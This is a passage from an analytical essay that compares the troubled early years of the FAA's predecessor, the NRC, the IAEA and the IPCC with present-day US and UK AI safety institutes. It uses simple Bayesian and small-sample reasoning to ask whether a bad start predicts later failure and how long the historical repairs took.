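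An observer would have forecast that the branch would protect the industry rather than its passengers. That forecast would have been fairly accurate for the next few years but badly wrong for the FAA of the 1980s. The Attorney General ruled in February 1930 that the statistics satisfied the law. That August the branch's new head, Clarence Young, conceded that the policy was "rapidly becoming untenable", but Congress did not change the law until 1934. In 1935, Time found that reports had appeared on only a few minor crashes.

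By 1978, the new NRC had already been through the Browns Ferry fire and Robert Pollard's resignation. An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis had just reviewed the agency's study of reactor risks. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible".

The NRC's founding law required an audit of its first five years. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) described the agency's performance as slow, indecisive and cautious, "in a word, complacent". It found that the NRC relied heavily on companies to detect their own defects and sometimes deliberately kept fines low. The audit came out ten months after Three Mile Island, so hindsight may have made it harsher. But it drew on 50 earlier GAO reports, and four of the five commissioners broadly agreed with it.

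A pessimist who forecast a serious nuclear accident in 1978 would have been right within a year. An optimist would have pointed out that no reactor accident had hurt a member of the public. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, thought this record was part of the problem because it had turned a belief that plants were safe enough into a conviction. A calm start can therefore mislead too. By 2000, however, pessimism would also have looked wrong.

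By 1991 the IPCC had delivered its first report and lost the treaty talks to a separate committee, which held its third session in Nairobi that September (United Nations, 1991). The committee's executive secretary attended the panel's August session in Geneva because of the two bodies' "special relationship", according to the meeting report (IPCC, 1991). This was a small sign that governments still had a use for the panel, though an observer might have concluded otherwise from the loss of the talks.

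The table scores these forecasts. They are reconstructions, and anyone who writes them today knows how the stories ended.

| Body and year | Likely forecast | About ten years later | About thirty years later or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1960 | A minor aid agency | Wrong | Mostly wrong, though it was missing Iraq's secret programme |
| Aeronautics Branch, 1929 | A protector of the industry | Mostly right | Wrong about its successors |
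| NRC, 1978 | A serious accident and weak oversight | Right about the accident | Mostly wrong, despite Davis-Besse |
| IPCC, 1991 | A panel that governments no longer need | Wrong | Wrong about its science and standing |
| US center, 2026 | A small office that reports privately to the White House | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| UK institute, 2026 | A useful adviser with insecure access | Not yet known | Not yet known |

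The gloomy forecasts were moderately accurate over ten years and inaccurate over thirty. The other four bodies fit this pattern only loosely. An observer of the OTA in 1977 would have expected it to close soon, but it lasted almost two more decades. The CSB looked hopeless in 2000 but later became productive. The MMS probably looked fine in 1985. A forecast based on trouble in the third year would have been right over the long term for the UN commission, whose members disagreed about its basic purpose.

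The US center most resembles the Aeronautics Branch of 1929. Both belonged to the Commerce Department, and according to the FAA, the branch's research division was part of the Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. Both stopped publishing findings about particular products, and members of Congress demanded to know why.

The branch's silence ended only after years of argument, a crash that killed a national celebrity, and a new law. The branch's critics also had two advantages over the center's critics. The 1926 Act required the department to publish the causes of accidents, so Bratton could accuse it of breaking the law. Airliner crashes were also public knowledge, so senators knew which reports to ask for. The center has no statutory duty to publish, and outsiders may not know which models it has tested.

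The UK institute is closer to the IAEA of 1960, since both had capable staff but needed permission to see what mattered most. American policy shut both out for a time. The IAEA waited almost two decades to get into most of Western Europe, while the institute regained its access within weeks. The institute also has a supportive government and a growing budget, advantages the IAEA lacked under its first director.

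### What four out of four is worth

The four agencies that lasted all had early turbulence. Suppose, generously, that they are a random sample of effective bodies. A simple way to estimate how common early turbulence is among such bodies is Laplace's rule of succession:

estimate = (cases with the feature + 1) / (all cases + 2) = (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6, or about 83 percent.

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we thought every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. It is more sensible than concluding from four cases that the rate must be 100 percent, but it gives no idea of the uncertainty. An exact 95 percent confidence interval does. Its lower end is the rate p at which four out of four would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

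p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.40.

With only four cases, the interval for the share of effective bodies that went through turbulence runs from about 40 percent to 100 percent, so the true share could be less than half or nearly all.

The 83 percent alone doesn't give the chance that a troubled institute will turn out well, because that chance also depends on how often ineffective bodies have early trouble. We can't estimate that rate from the four agencies.

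The next table uses assumed values for the missing numbers. It starts from a 40 percent chance that a new body will be effective and updates that chance using the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. The starting chance, all the rates for ineffective bodies and the 10 percent in the fourth row are illustrative.

| Sign | Share of effective bodies with it | Share of ineffective bodies with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success after seeing it |
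|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any early turbulence | 83% | 80% | 1.04 | 41% |
| The same, at the low end of the interval | 40% | 80% | 0.50 | 25% |
| The same, at the high end | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 45% |
| Loss of control over publication | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 14% |
| The same, estimated from the four agencies | 33% | 40% | 0.83 | 36% |

If ineffective bodies have early turbulence almost as often as effective ones, learning about it raises the forecast only from 40 to 41 percent. This is the optimist's position, and it is plausible because turbulence is defined broadly enough to include losing a leader, some money or some trust, which will happen to most public bodies over ten years.

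A narrower sign can be more informative because it is rarer. In the fourth row, losing control over publication lowers a body's estimated chance of success from 40 to 14 percent. Keeping control raises it to 50 percent, because 90 percent of effective bodies and 60 percent of ineffective ones would keep control, a ratio of 1.5.

There is good reason to expect publication to matter more than a change of director, because outsiders can find mistakes in published reasoning, as they did with the IPCC's glacier claim. But the numbers in the fourth row are invented, and the historical cases do not support them well. One of the four successful lines of agencies, the aviation regulators, stopped publishing. Applying Laplace's rule to one case in four gives 33 percent, and using that figure removes most of the effect. The exact interval for one in four runs from under 1 percent to about 81 percent.

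### Rival explanations for later success

If early trouble does not explain how the bodies turned out, the agency histories suggest other possible explanations: accidents, agreement between great powers, protection by statute, and the interests of industry.

Accidents explain much of what happened later. Three Mile Island led to the NRC's main reforms, and the Grand Canyon collision sped up the creation of the FAA. Three Mile Island also restored the credibility of the NRC's discredited risk study. In January 1979 the commission had told its staff to use such methods with caution, and a later head of reactor regulation said this "had a chilling effect on the staff". The accident that March showed that the study had correctly identified small leaks and operator error as serious risks.

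But an accident can also destroy a body, as Deepwater Horizon did the MMS. Accidents tend to strengthen regulation, but governments may give the new powers to a different body. Accidents also cannot explain the IPCC, or the Soviet decision in 1963 to support IAEA safeguards.

Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union does explain that decision's effects. The number of states with safeguards agreements almost tripled between 1964 and 1970, whereas the UN commission had failed earlier because the two powers disagreed. This explanation fits the international nuclear bodies well but has little to do with the NRC or the FAA, which each needed the support of only one government. For the UK institute, the relevant agreement is between the British and US governments.

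Statutory protection is weaker than it looks, since it did not keep the OTA open or make the Aeronautics Branch publish its findings. But a law still gives critics something to cite, and the survival studies found that agencies Congress created were less likely to close.

An industry can have reasons both to support and to oppose a safety body's work. The aviation industry asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s but objected when the government published the causes of particular crashes. Companies gain when the public believes all of them are safe, but a report about one company's failure immediately hurts that company.

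This matters for the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House launched in autumn 2026 to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. The nuclear industry's INPO shows that such an organisation can work, but the NRC backed INPO. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the new force has no statutory authority. Airlines and reactor owners also knew that an accident at one company would frighten customers away from the whole industry, but it is not clear that AI companies face the same risk.

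Eight cases are too few to show which of the four explanations is best. Each explanation can be present or absent, which makes 16 possible combinations, and eight bodies can cover at most half of them. At the NRC, several of the explanations probably applied together.

### How long repairs took

Even if agencies that start badly usually become good ones, they may improve too late. The next table divides the time before a major repair into the years until a fault became impossible to ignore and the years governments then took to respond.

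| Body | Opened | Fault exposed | Major repair | Years until exposure | Years to respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulators | 1926 | 1956, Grand Canyon | 1958, FAA created | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| IAEA | 1957 | 1991, Iraq | 1997, Additional Protocol | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| IPCC | 1988 | 2010, glacier error | 2010, outside review | 22 | Under 1 | 22 |
| NRC | 1975 | 1979, Three Mile Island | 1980, reorganisation | 4 | 1 | 5 |

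How long reform took in each history depends partly on which reform one counts, and choosing the largest gives a longer time. Congress fixed the problem of secrecy over air crashes after eight years, the IPCC improved its review rules after 11, and the IAEA got much wider safeguards after 14. Governments also took about two years to adopt most of the changes that the 2010 review of the IPCC recommended.

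Even so, most of the delay came before the fault was exposed. Once it was, governments acted within about six years, and usually within two. Experts had often known about the fault much earlier, but governments had lacked a reason to act that they could not ignore. American planners had explained the weakness of nuclear inspection in the 1940s, and dozens of aircraft had collided in the six years before 1956.

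If each AI developer replaced its best model only every six months, a two-year response would span four generations of models, and the IAEA's 40 years would span 80. If an AI safety institute took as long as these earlier bodies to fix a fault, the fix would therefore apply to technology very different from the technology that had exposed it.

An institute's faults could come to light faster than this, because far more people use AI models than ever worked near a reactor. Some faults can also be fixed quickly because the institutes have no statute. The UK institute, for example, regained early access without a new law, though another official decision could end that access just as quickly. A body that publishes nothing could still hide its faults for as long as the Aeronautics Branch did, or longer.

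### What small comparisons can establish

In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson criticised researchers who compare a few cases and rule out as a cause any factor the cases share. In his example, two drunk drivers run a red light and only one crashes, because another car happens to be coming. A researcher using this method would conclude that the other car caused the crash and that drink played no part, since both drivers were drunk.

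It would be the same mistake to conclude that early turbulence was harmless just because all four lasting agencies went through it and later did well. It may have harmed all of them. Without its hostile board and the EURATOM agreement, the IAEA might have had working safeguards in large reactors years earlier.

The sample of eight bodies also has survivorship bias, a form of choosing cases by their outcome, which the political scientist Barbara Geddes criticised in 1990. Even without that bias, detecting a real difference between effective and ineffective bodies would take a much larger sample. If half of effective bodies and 80 percent of ineffective ones had early turbulence, a researcher would need about 40 of each for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

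The NRC became effective after a bad first decade, so a bad start doesn't rule out later success for a technical body. It is harder to show from these cases that a calm start doesn't guarantee a good body, because the MMS's early calm may only reflect a gap in the record.

Small samples can also support a claim that something is necessary for success. Douglas Dion, another political scientist, argued in 1998 that choosing only successful cases is a reasonable way to test such a claim, because a single success without the supposed requirement would refute it. The cases give less support if the feature is common anyway. Suppose all four lasting agencies kept most of their experts, and we had initially put the probability that this was necessary at 50 percent. If only half of successful bodies would keep most of their experts even when it wasn't necessary, the four cases raise that probability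 to 94 percent. If 90 percent would, they raise it only to 60 percent. Most public bodies keep most of their staff from year to year, so 60 percent is more realistic.

Historians can learn more from a single case by looking for evidence of how one event led to another, which political scientists call process tracing. Some evidence is so specific that it would be hard to explain if a claim were false. In October 1929, for example, officials told a newspaper that the Aeronautics Branch had stopped publishing because its reports caused a "storm of protest" from the industry. That is much better evidence of industry pressure than any count of agencies. Similar evidence about the US center, such as an internal instruction to stop releasing evaluations, would show whether its silence came from political pressure, a security rule or a shortage of staff.
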